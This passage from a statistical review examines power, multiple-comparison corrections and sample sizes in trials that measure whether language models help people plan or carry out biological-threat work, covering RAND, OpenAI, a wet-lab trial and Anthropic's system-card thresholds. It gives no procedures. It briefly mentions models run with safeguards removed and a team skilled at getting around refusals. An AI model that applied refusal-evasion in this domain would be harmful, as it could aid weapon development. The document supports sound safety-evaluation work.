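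0.88 × √(2/4) = 0.62 points

With only four teams per arm, the power calculation needs the t-distribution, which gives a multiplier of about 3.4 and a minimum detectable effect of 2.1 points at 80 percent power. The usual multiplier of 2.8 would give 1.75 points. An uplift of 2.1 points would have raised the average plan from 3.5 to 5.6, higher than any of the 12 teams scored. If a model truly added one point, a large improvement on this scale, the trial had roughly a one-in-four chance of a significant result.

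With two arms of six teams, the minimum detectable effect would have been about 1.6 points. Testing a second model raised it by about a third, to 2.1 points, whereas dilution alone would have raised it by 22 percent. The rest of the increase comes from estimating the spread from fewer teams, which has a negligible effect in a trial of several hundred people but not in a trial of 12 teams. Using all three arms to estimate the spread would remove most of this additional increase and lower the minimum detectable effect to about 2.0 points.

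Mouton and colleagues give a more favorable figure. They write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. But 1.0 point matches the smallest observed difference that would have been significant with the two models pooled, and a true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For 80 percent power, the pooled comparison needs a true effect of about 1.4 points, or about 1.7 if all arms really vary equally and the internet-only teams scored close together by chance.

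The tenfold figure also looks too low. With 120 teams, a difference of 0.22 would have a p-value of about 0.12. The trial would need about 16 times the original sample for that difference to just reach significance, and about 33 times for 80 percent power, or close to 400 teams and 1,200 people. Detecting an effect of one point would be a more realistic aim, requiring about 14 teams per arm, or 42 teams and 126 people across the three arms, and up to about 10,000 hours of their time.

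The trial could have gained some of the missing precision without recruiting anyone. Every scenario appeared once in each arm, so the analyst can treat scenarios as blocks and compare the arms within each one. The second scenario was easier than the first, with its three teams averaging 4.22 against 2.69. A test that ignores the scenarios counts this difference in difficulty as random noise between teams. A blocked analysis removes it by also subtracting each scenario's average, which reduces the sum of squares from 7.01 to 3.06. Estimating those averages reduces the divisor from 9 to 6, so the standard deviation becomes √(3.06/6), or 0.71 points. The minimum detectable effect for one model against the control falls from 2.1 to about 1.7 points.

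Blocking does not change the conclusion, since the differences between the arms stay the same and none is close to significant. The gain from blocking is also uncertain, because twelve scores only roughly estimate the standard deviation within arms, which could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 points.

The null result is still informative despite the trial's low power. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends following a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a bound chosen in advance. For a safety question, only the upper bound matters. At the one-sided 5 percent level, the RAND data rule out an average uplift of more than about 0.6 points for the two models pooled, because the pooled estimate happened to fall below zero. For LLM A alone, they rule out only an uplift of more than about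 1.6 points. The trial therefore provided better evidence about the average of its two models than about either model, and a developer deciding whether to release LLM A would have learned little from the scores.

Choosing the bound is difficult. Vaccaro and colleagues measure uplift as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it, which gives 0.94 for the RAND trial. They offer a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest effect of concern. But on a 9-point scale where the control arm averages 3.52, even flawless plans would give a ratio of only 2.6, so a ratio threshold suits success rates or counts better than grades.

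### How much the choice of team members mattered

Mouton and colleagues also ran three extra teams on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One used LLM A and scored 2.12, and the other used LLM B and scored 1.25. The third team was skilled with language models, including at getting around refusals, but had no background in biology or operations. It used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams.

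Three teams with the same model and scenario scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24. That four-point range is about seven times the average difference between LLM B and the internet alone. Mouton and colleagues conclude that team composition seems to matter more than access to a model, and Walsh (2024), comparing the two trials in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reaches the same conclusion. Based on the chat logs and interviews, the best team owed its score mainly to diligent reading of the academic literature, not to the model or the team's skill at getting around refusals.

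We can't tell from three teams chosen to be unusual how much team composition matters in general. The organizers added the third team during the trial, after other teams had struggled to get useful answers. Only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. None of the extra teams worked with the internet alone, so their scores can't be used to estimate how much a model helps novices.

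A trial can gain power without adding teams if the teams vary less. Halving the spread between teams would reduce the minimum detectable effect as much as quadrupling the number of teams. Mouton and colleagues suggest standardizing the teams' skills and giving every team the same background information at the start, since some of the variation came from teams setting themselves easier or harder goals. However, standardizing skills narrows the range of possible attackers to which the result applies.

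### One hundred people working alone

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that avoided the problem of teams by testing 100 people individually. Fifty were experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, 25 people chosen at random had only internet access, and the other 25 also had GPT-4. The students used the standard model, while the experts used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions.

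Each participant attempted five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The typical participant needed about three hours. The 100 observations therefore took at most 500 hours of participants' time, compared with up to 2,880 hours for RAND's 12. The tasks were correspondingly shorter and more artificial than RAND's, and they had reference answers that made them easier to grade.

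The trial had five outcomes: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and the participants' own rating of difficulty. Graders scored the first three from 1 to 10 without knowing which arm an answer came from. For accuracy, a participant who missed an early step got no points for later ones. Walsh objects that someone who made one early error and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who found nothing. Such a rule can be realistic, but it makes scores depend heavily on a few steps, which probably adds noise.

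With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. Completeness was 0.82 points higher among experts and 0.41 points higher among students. Innovation, time and difficulty showed no clear difference. OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant and described the uplift in accuracy as mild at most.

These results do not show that experts gain more from AI than students do, because the experts also had a less restricted model. The difference between the two uplifts is also only 0.63 points, and its standard error would be about 0.6 points if people's average accuracy within an arm had a standard deviation of 1.5.

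### The dispute over the correction

OpenAI ran 50 one-sided t-tests, one for each combination of five outcomes, five tasks and two groups. A Bonferroni correction lowered the significance threshold for each test from 5 percent to 0.1 percent, and no test met it. OpenAI adds in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only thing tested.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this footnote contained the real result. He wrote that the Bonferroni correction guards against researchers who have no clear hypothesis, try many comparisons and report the one that worked. This trial had one obvious hypothesis, that access to a language model makes people more accurate, and a single t-test would have supported it. He therefore thought the correction was unnecessary and made the risk look smaller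 than it was.

Marcus complained that the write-up gave no p-value for the single test, but the footnote limits how much the scores can have varied, so the effect of the correction can be estimated. With 25 people per arm, a difference must be at least 1.68 standard errors to be significant at the one-sided 5 percent level. If the experts' difference of 0.88 points was significant, the standard deviation of people's average accuracy was at most about 1.9 points. For the students' difference of 0.25 points to be significant on its own, the standard deviation would have to be about 0.5 points or less, which is implausible on this scale. The footnote must therefore refer to the experts or to both groups together.

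Suppose that the standard deviation was 1.5 points, and that a person's scores on any two tasks had a correlation of 0.3. These are illustrative values, not estimates from the data. Scores on a single task vary more than averages over five. If s is the standard deviation for one task and ρ the correlation between tasks, then

standard deviation of the average = s√((1 + 4ρ)/5)

With these values, s is about 2.26 points. The table shows how the minimum detectable effect depends on the number of tests, at 80 percent power with 25 people per arm.

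| Tests corrected for | What the researchers test | Significance level | Minimum detectable effect (standard deviations) | Minimum detectable effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts' average accuracy | 5% | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| 2 | Average accuracy in each group | 2.5% | 0.81 | 1.2 |
| 10 | The average of each outcome in each group | 0.5% | 1.00 | 1.5 |
| 50 | Each outcome on each task in each group | 0.1% | 1.17 | 2.6 |

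The points in the last two rows measure accuracy. The minimum detectable effect is about two and a half times as large with 50 planned tests as with one. The stricter Bonferroni threshold accounts for a factor of about 1.6, and splitting the average into separate tasks accounts for a further factor of 1.5. The second factor would remain if the researchers dropped the correction.

If GPT-4 truly raised experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on every task, one test of average accuracy would have about a 65 percent chance of detecting the increase, while each of the 50 corrected single-task tests would have about a 4 percent chance. To reach 80 percent power for the same effect, the researchers would need about 36 experts per arm with the test of average accuracy and about 205 per arm with the single-task tests.

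Marcus is therefore right on his main point. A correction for 50 tests is appropriate for claiming an effect on a particular task and outcome, but the trial's main question was whether the model helped at all, and the 50 tests had almost no power to answer it. The tests were also correlated because the same people did every task, which makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary.

The uncorrected result isn't necessarily strong. OpenAI listed five outcomes without naming one as primary, so anyone who now picks total accuracy does so after seeing the data. Still, accuracy is a natural choice, and a skeptic might ask only for a correction for the two groups of participants. Under the assumptions above, the experts' result has a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, which remains significant after a correction for two tests but not for ten.

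Some of the supporting arguments in Marcus are weaker. In a second analysis, OpenAI counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. Among experts, the GPT-4 arm did better on all five tasks, and Marcus compares this to five coins all landing tails, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if chance put more capable people in the GPT-4 arm, that arm would tend to do better on all of them. The probability that chance alone would favor GPT-4 on all five tasks is about 1 in 10 if the correlation between tasks is 0.3, and 1 in 6 if it is 0.5.

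A colleague he quotes predicts that a combined analysis would be "massively significant" because nine of ten comparisons between the arms pointed the same way, but the combined evidence is only suggestive. If the ten were independent, at least nine would favor GPT-4 by chance about 1 percent of the time. With the same correlation of 0.3 within each group of participants, the figure is about 5 percent. Averaging the accuracy gains of experts and students gives 0.57 points, with a standard error of 0.3 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.03.

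Marcus also points out that on one task four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a score of 8, compared with one of 25 without it, a fourfold difference. But that ratio is based on only five successes. If they were distributed at random among the 50 experts, at least four would be in the GPT-4 arm 17 percent of the time, and this task was one of five and was picked afterwards. A trial designed to detect a rise from 4 to 16 percent with 80 percent power would need about 77 experts per arm, even with a one-sided test. Marcus dislikes cutoffs like the score of 8 because they discard information, and he calls for a larger trial with a single preregistered test, which is a better way to settle the question than reanalyzing data from 100 people.

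The disagreement was partly about how the press read the result. OpenAI did not find the lack of significance reassuring. It wrote that access to the research version may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats, and that usual statistical practice guards against false positives even though missing a real risk may do more harm. Vaccaro and colleagues want uplift studies to use lenient corrections and to publish raw and corrected p-values together. If the footnote had given the raw p-value, readers could have applied whichever correction they thought right. Vaccaro and colleagues also ask for 95 percent power, and the trial had far less. With one planned test and the assumptions used here, requiring 95 percent power would raise the minimum detectable effect from 1.1 to 1.4 points.

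### Limits on participants and tools

Cost limits the size of most trials, including this one, in which experts were paid $100 an hour, according to Walsh. OpenAI also wanted to keep the numbers down because each run of the trial leaves a new group of people who know more about creating biological threats, and the total grows as other developers run trials. It therefore aimed to expose as few people as it could without compromising the study. It screened the participants, had them sign confidentiality agreements, and based each task on a different process and agent so that nobody would learn how to complete one threat from beginning to end.

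OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 people the trial could detect only very large effects. A bigger budget cannot fully solve this kind of problem, because the number of participants is limited. People in the control arm count towards the limit too, because they research the same tasks on the internet. Because the total number of participants is close to fixed, every added arm makes the others smaller.

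For security reasons, GPT-4 could not browse the web or run data analysis in this trial, although OpenAI thought such tools might make it considerably more useful. The result therefore applies only to GPT-4 without these tools. To measure what the tools contribute, OpenAI would have needed a third arm. Splitting the 50 experts three ways leaves about 17 per arm and raises the minimum detectable effect for average accuracy from 1.1 to about 1.3 points, even with no correction for the extra comparison. Giving the tools to everyone in the GPT-4 arm would have kept the arms at 25, but the trial could not then have separated the effect of the tools from that of the model.

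How people used the model could also have weakened the measured effect. Some participants in the GPT-4 arms never consulted it, and about 10 percent of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1 percent of the experts'. Non-use reduces the average difference between arms, just as leakage into the control arm does. OpenAI defends letting participants choose by arguing that real attackers might also ignore a useful tool. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure the effect of having access to the model, but it underestimates the effect of using it.

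A later trial of written plans, by Gupta and colleagues, was much larger. It had 527 participants, recruited by inviting more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered. Because the trial covered four subject areas, though, its largest group was only about twice the size of one of OpenAI's. The rule for declaring an uplift was also demanding. The improvement had to be significant after a Bonferroni correction and equal at least 10 percent of the scale's range, which on OpenAI's scale of 1 to 10 would be 0.9 points, just above the experts' 0.88. It also had to appear both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. If each comparison had 80 percent power and the two were independent, the chance of passing both would be 64 percent.

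## The eight-week laboratory trial and the problem of rare success

Trials of written plans cannot show whether a chatbot helps people do physical laboratory work. Hong and colleagues tested this in the summer of 2025. Their trial had 153 participants, compared with ten or fewer in earlier hands-on studies, but only nine completed the sequence of tasks that served as the main outcome. The trial therefore had little power to detect a modest uplift, even though it had only one tool arm.

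The participants were mostly undergraduates with very little laboratory experience. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in four-hour sessions and with almost no instructions. The core sequence consisted of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production, and it modeled the construction of a virus using low-risk materials. The organizers blocked AI tools in the control arm, and the models in the bundle arm ran without safety classifiers. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before being randomly assigned to an arm, and the staff who judged the results did not know which arm each participant was in. Only four control participants reported using AI tools during the study, so leakage can hardly have hidden a large effect.

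| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 0.192 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 0.329 |
| RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 0.290 |

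For the core sequence, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. The trial therefore gives good evidence against the 21.6-point improvement its planners had assumed. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, points out that one or two lucky participants can substantially change such a result. If two more people in the bundle arm had succeeded, the ratio of the success rates would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18. With five successes in the control arm, the bundle arm would have needed 13, or about 2.6 times the control arm's rate, for a significant result.

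The cell culture result is more suggestive. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 percent succeeded with the models and 62.5 percent without them (p = 0.025). Restricting the analysis to regular attenders loses some of the protection of random assignment, although 64 people remained in each arm. Neither p-value is below 0.0125, the threshold under a Bonferroni correction for the four tasks that the trial treated as secondary outcomes.

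### How the planning went wrong

The researchers had combined separate estimates for the three core tasks to get the planned success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 percent. For the control arm, Hong and colleagues assumed success rates of 53 percent in cell culture, 58.5 percent in cloning and 42 percent in virus production, with a correlation of 0.4 between the first and the last. The probability of succeeding at both cell culture and virus production is then

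0.53 × 0.42 + 0.4 × √(0.53 × 0.47 × 0.42 × 0.58) = 0.321

Multiplying this by 0.585 for cloning gives 0.188.

The figure for cell culture was almost exactly right, but the other two were more than three times too high. The final rate was about 2.9 times too high, and the error would have been larger if the same people had not tended to succeed at several tasks. If success on each task had been independent of success on the others, the observed rates imply that about one of the 76 control participants would have completed the sequence, but five did.

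A trial with a sequence of tasks is difficult to plan because errors in the estimated success rates multiply. The final success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, where each rate counts only people who passed the earlier stages. Overestimating the rate at each of three stages by 42 percent overestimates the final rate by a factor of 2.9.

The time limit probably made this worse. Participants could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, which took the median control participant about 45 of the trial's 58 days. Many therefore had little or no time left for virus production.

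Asking experts would not have corrected the estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 percent for the control arm and 27 percent for the bundle arm. Virologists did worst, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with medians of 8 and 16 percent.

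For 90 percent power, a trial based on the superforecasters' medians would have needed about 280 people per arm instead of 75. The survey came too late to influence recruitment, but running a similar one before recruitment would cost little compared with a trial that is too small.

### The power the trial had

Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power using the 6.6 percent success rate they observed in the control arm. They expressed possible effects as odds ratios. For a success rate p, the odds of success are p/(1 − p), and an odds ratio of 2 means that the models double these odds. The trial had about 36 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise the success rate to 12.3 percent, and 73 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 3, which would raise it to 17.4 percent.

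Even these figures look too high for the test that the trial used. The researchers had planned a test based on the normal distribution, but so few people succeeded that they switched to Fisher's exact test before unblinding. Fisher's test calculates how likely each split of the successes between the arms would be if the models had no effect. Because successes come in whole numbers, the test's false positive rate is usually below the 5 percent allowed, which reduces its power. Summing over all possible results gives a power of roughly 24 percent for an odds ratio of 2 and 59 percent for an odds ratio of 3.

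A second tool arm, with 51 people in each group and a Bonferroni correction, would have lowered the power further. For an odds ratio of 2, the difference is 5.8 percentage points and its standard error is

√[(0.066 × 0.934 + 0.123 × 0.877)/51] = 0.058

The true effect is then about one standard error, while significance requires 1.96 standard errors, so the power is roughly 17 percent. The same approximation gives 34 percent for the trial as it was run, close to the published 36, and 26 percent for three arms without a correction. Dilution and the correction each account for about half of the loss. For an odds ratio of 3, the power would fall from 67 to 40 percent.

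### Why the success rate can matter more than the number of arms

The lower-than-planned success rate reduced the trial's power about as much as two additional tool arms would have. The planners expected the models to multiply the success rate by 2.15. With that effect and the observed base rate of 6.6 percent, a trial with one tool arm would have had about 46 percent power. At the planned base rate, a trial that divided the same number of people among three tool arms and a control would have had 49 percent power after a Bonferroni correction.

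The sample-size formula shows why. For a one-sided test with 80 percent power, the number of people per arm is

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

where 6.18 is the square of 1.645 + 0.84. Suppose that a tool multiplies the success rate by R, so that p₂ = Rp₁. When success is rare, the terms 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂ are close to 1, and the formula simplifies to

n ≈ 6.18 × (R + 1)/[p₁(R − 1)²]

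Halving the base rate therefore roughly doubles the number of people needed to detect the same relative improvement.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold. A trial would need about 1,300 people per arm to detect a 1.4-fold rise from 6.6 percent in the core sequence. It would need only about 160 per arm to detect the gap they observed in cell culture, even though that relative improvement is smaller, at 1.25-fold. Testing two tools on cell culture, with a Bonferroni correction, would take about 590 people in total, compared with about 2,600 for testing one tool on the core sequence.

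The cell culture figure is right only if the true gap is the observed 13.6 points. The confidence interval runs from −1.8 to 28.1 points, and if the true gap is 8 points, a trial needs about 460 people per arm. Planners who use an earlier trial's most encouraging result as their expected effect will usually recruit too few people.

Active Site explains that differences in the individual tasks were easier to detect because their success rates were closer to 50 percent. This is right if a tool multiplies the success rate or the odds of success, but wrong if it adds a fixed number of percentage points. The table shows, to the nearest five, how many people each arm needs for 80 percent power with a one-sided test and a single tool arm.

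| Success rate in the control arm | 1.4-fold rise | Doubling of the odds | Rise of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 1,290 | 315 | 125 |
| 10% | 815 | 220 | 155 |
| 18.8% | 380 | 140 | 220 |
| 30% | 195 | 110 | 280 |
| 50% | 70 | 105 | 305 |

A rise of 10 percentage points is easier to detect from a low base because outcomes vary less when almost everyone fails. But from 6.6 percent, such a rise would multiply the success rate by 2.5. Rare success therefore makes modest relative improvements hard to detect, but not large jumps. With 153 people and one tool arm, the trial had about 86 percent power to detect a rise of 15 points, using the normal approximation. With two tool arms and a Bonferroni correction, the same number of people would have given about 61 percent power.

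Researchers should therefore decide in advance what kind of improvement matters. If the worry is that a model will turn a rare skill into a common one, a trial can accept a low base rate and may even be able to include a second arm. Testing whether a new model is slightly more helpful than the old one requires an outcome that many participants achieve.

### Choosing outcomes and running pilots

Measuring an easier outcome would make success more common, but it can change the question being studied. The core sequence was the primary outcome because failing any one of its tasks means failing to construct a virus, and success in cell culture alone is much weaker evidence of danger. Intermediate milestones are a compromise, but they have to come early enough for many people to reach them. Hong and colleagues preregistered a milestone for each task and later concluded that the milestones came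 too late. In the control arm, 23.7 percent reached the cloning milestone, hardly more than the 18.4 percent who completed the task.

Success on an easy step must also reflect real progress. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reexamined the step of the cloning task in which participants chose their materials. Of the 60 people in the bundle arm who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly. But many of them had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that only 29 used a correct combination and a suitable method in their last attempt.

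This recount raises the completion rate for the cloning task from 21 percent (12 of 56 people) to 41 percent (12 of 29). The lower rate made poor manual skill look like the main obstacle, but the higher rate suggests that bad advice from the models was an important obstacle too. A step that almost everyone passes is also a poor outcome measure for a trial, because it leaves little room for a better model to improve the results.

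Researchers can sometimes get more information from a task without making it easier, for example by measuring how soon people succeed. In cell culture, comparing times to success gave a one-sided p-value of 0.012, while comparing how many people succeeded by the end gave 0.059. Both analyses used the same 153 people. The timing analysis was exploratory, so it is not strong evidence of uplift, but a later trial could make time to success its primary outcome. Measuring time helps most when many people eventually succeed, so it would have added little for the core sequence, which had nine successes.

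Measuring participants' abilities beforehand could also help. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a nonverbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding in cell culture. The researchers gave this test at the end of the study. Giving it at the start and adjusting for it in the analysis might have improved precision as much as adding about 10 percent more participants.

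The main purpose of a pilot is to estimate the base rate, and small pilots do this imprecisely. If four of 20 pilot participants succeed without AI, the estimated rate is 20 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 42 percent. The number of people per arm needed to detect a 1.4-fold rise could therefore be from about 110 to more than 1,000. With the same success rate in a pilot of 50 people, the interval narrows to 11 to 33 percent, but the largest plausible sample size is still more than four times the smallest.

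A pilot should also run the whole sequence under the real time limit. Testing each task separately can give accurate success rates but miss the effect of people running out of time. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or a longer trial. Each extra week would have added about 3,000 participant hours to a total of almost 24,000, but might have raised the success rate enough to be more useful than recruiting additional people.

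### What another model costs

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, gives this figure in a post for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. He argues that the main barrier to more trials is finding skilled staff, since this one took a team of four more than a year. He adds that most costs are fixed and that, once researchers have recruited participants, giving them another model is straightforward.

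This is clearly true of a bundle arm, although a trial with such an arm cannot isolate the new model's contribution. In the eight-week trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42 percent of the text that participants exchanged with the models, Google's 33 percent and Anthropic's 26 percent, so the result does not mainly reflect any one developer's models.

Adding a separate arm also costs little if the number of participants stays the same, but it lowers power from 34 to 17 percent in the earlier calculation. Keeping every arm at its original size would require 76 more people, and their cost depends on how much of the budget was fixed. Participants received hourly pay, and at an illustrative $20 an hour, 156 hours would cost about $3,100 per person. That is a quarter of the average cost per participant, before materials or supervision. The table therefore assumes that either half or three quarters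 of the $1.9 million was fixed.

| Share of the cost that is fixed | 76 more people for a third arm | Two-arm trial with 160 people per arm | Two-arm trial with 1,290 people per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $0.5 million | $2.9 million | $17 million |
| Three quarters | $0.2 million | $2.4 million | $9 million |

On either assumption, a full-size third arm would add about 10 to 25 percent to the trial's cost. This supports Righetti's view that testing several models together is more efficient than running a separate trial for each. But correcting for multiple comparisons would require more participants, and some fixed costs would rise in steps. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and the organizers split participants between morning and afternoon sessions to have enough workstations. A third arm would probably need another room or another daily session.

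The larger trial in the table that could detect a 1.4-fold rise in the core sequence would cost several times as much as this one, even if three quarters of the original budget went to fixed costs. It would also need to recruit about 2,600 novices who could attend for eight weeks. Using cell culture as the outcome would save far more money than leaving out a tool arm.

### What a repeat of the trial could detect

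Work published in 2026 has added to the evidence without repeating the trial on this scale. The larger trial by Gupta and colleagues tested only written plans, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, published in November 2026, used the records of the same 153 people. The reanalysis found that 2026 models no longer make several consequential mistakes that mid-2025 models made, so a new trial might well find a larger uplift.

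The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. After learning the 2025 results, they predicted a median success rate of 7 percent for people with AI if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. If the control arm stayed at 6.6 percent, detecting a rise to 11 percent with 80 percent power would take about 510 people per arm. Detecting a rise to 7 percent would take about 49,000 per arm, which is impractical for a laboratory trial.

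The survey also included a question about a repeat in which 5 percent of people succeeded with the internet alone and 25 percent with AI. By the normal approximation, a trial with two tool arms and a Bonferroni correction would need about 46 people per arm, or 138 in total, to detect this fivefold uplift with 80 percent power. A repeat with 153 people could therefore test two tools separately for an effect this large. An exact test would have somewhat less power, however, because only two or three successes would be expected in the control arm.

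## Developers' trials that compare successive models

Developers want to know whether a new model helps people more than the previous one did. Anthropic has tried to find out through a series of small trials, usually with one group of people for each model. It reports most of them in system cards, the documents that describe how it tested a model before release. Most groups had 12 people or fewer. Groups that small can detect a very large effect, but they usually can't rank successive models or show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

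Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes one of the smallest trials, a laboratory pilot from 2024. Eight people carried out basic procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. If each arm had four people, the trial could have reliably detected only a difference of about 2.4 standard deviations or more. Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive and co-sponsored a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic's description of that study fits the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues.

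### The planning trial of May 2025

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. Each of two other groups also had one of the models, with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. The average scores were 25% ± 13% in the control group, 42% ± 11% with Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4.

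Anthropic measured uplift by dividing each model's average by the control average, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not require stricter protections. Opus 4 was close enough to 2.8 that Anthropic could not rule out the need for them, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

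The trial could not have produced a ratio of 5, because with the control group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given a ratio of 4. Anthropic also gave the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which would have been impossible too if it means a difference of 80 percentage points.

Anthropic did not explain the ± figures when it described the trial or when it revised the card in September 2025. They are probably either standard deviations of individual scores or 95 percent margins of error for the averages. They are unlikely to be standard errors, because with nine people per group, a standard error of 13 points would imply a standard deviation of 39 points. Scores between 0 and 100 percent that average 25 percent could vary that much only if nearly everyone scored close to 0 or 100.

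### Whether 2.53 is below 2.8

If the true ratio were 2.8, the true average with Opus 4 would equal 2.8 times the true control average. The observed averages differ from this by

63 − 2.8 × 25 = −7 points

Suppose that each group had nine people and that the standard deviation was 13 points. The standard error of this quantity is

13 × √((1 + 2.8²)/9) = 12.9 points

The result is about half a standard error from zero, so the data are quite compatible with a true ratio of 2.8. Fieller's method repeats this test for every possible ratio and keeps those it does not reject, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval. The table shows the intervals under both readings of the ± figures, using the t-distribution.

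| Meaning of the ± figures | Interval for Opus 4 (observed ratio 2.53) | Interval for Sonnet 4 (observed ratio 1.70) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 2.7 |
| 95 percent margin of error for the average | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.0 to 3.3 |

Whether the ± figures are standard deviations or margins of error, the trial is too imprecise to distinguish a ratio of 2.53 from the threshold of 2.8. Anthropic was therefore right not to treat 2.53 as a pass, although it argued from the closeness of the two numbers rather than from a confidence interval. For Sonnet 4, the interval ends just below 2.8 if the ± figures are standard deviations. If they are margins of error, the trial alone did not rule out a ratio above the threshold, and the decision on Sonnet 4 had to rest partly on Anthropic's other tests.

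The control group contributes almost 90 percent of the variance in this test, because multiplying its average by 2.8 also multiplies its random error. If one of the nine control participants had scored 23 percentage points lower, the control average would have fallen to about 22.4 percent and Opus 4's ratio would have reached 2.8, even with no change in the scores of participants who used the model.

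If Opus 4's true ratio is 2.53 and the standard deviation is 13 points, a trial would need about 200 people per group for a one-sided test to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the ratio is below 2.8. Making the control group 2.8 times as large as the AI group would reduce the total from about 400 to about 330. Unequal groups do little to reduce the sample size needed when researchers compare two averages directly, but they help more here because the test multiplies the control group's sampling error by 2.8.

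With nine people per group, the trial has at least an 80 percent chance of ruling out a ratio of 2.8 only if the model's true ratio is about 1.5 or lower. It can reliably clear a model that gives little uplift, but not one with a ratio of 2, which is also well within the range Anthropic considered acceptable.

### Differences between one model and the next

People with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 33 points if the ± figures are standard deviations, and from about 5 to 37 if they are margins of error. The trial therefore detected a difference between the two models, but its size is very uncertain. Anthropic notes that the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable than the final one, which may explain part of the gap.

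Unusually, this difference was larger than Sonnet 4's own uplift of 17 points. The gap of about 4 points between Sonnet 4 and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 is more typical. Anthropic had tested Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round, and its ratio under Deloitte's updated rubric was 1.53, which gives a score of about 38 percent with a control average of 25 percent.

The next table shows how many people each comparison would need for 80 percent power with a two-sided test, assuming the true differences equal the observed ones and scores have a standard deviation of 12 points.

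| Comparison | Difference in points | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 and control | 38 | 3 |
| Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 21 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4 and control | 17 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 3.7 | about 4 | about 140 |

If the ± figures are margins of error, the scores vary more and these numbers rise by roughly 70 percent. Either way, groups of 8 to 10 are large enough to detect a jump like the one from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 but far too small to detect the step from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4. Regrading the older plans with the new rubric removed one source of error, because a change in the rubric's strictness could easily have shifted scores by 4 points.

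### The virology protocol trials

Anthropic later gave people with doctorates in biology the harder task of writing a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but published piece of virology. Deloitte designed the trial and a rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) compares three models on this task, and the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) adds a fourth.

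| Model that participants used | Days to complete the task | Average score | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
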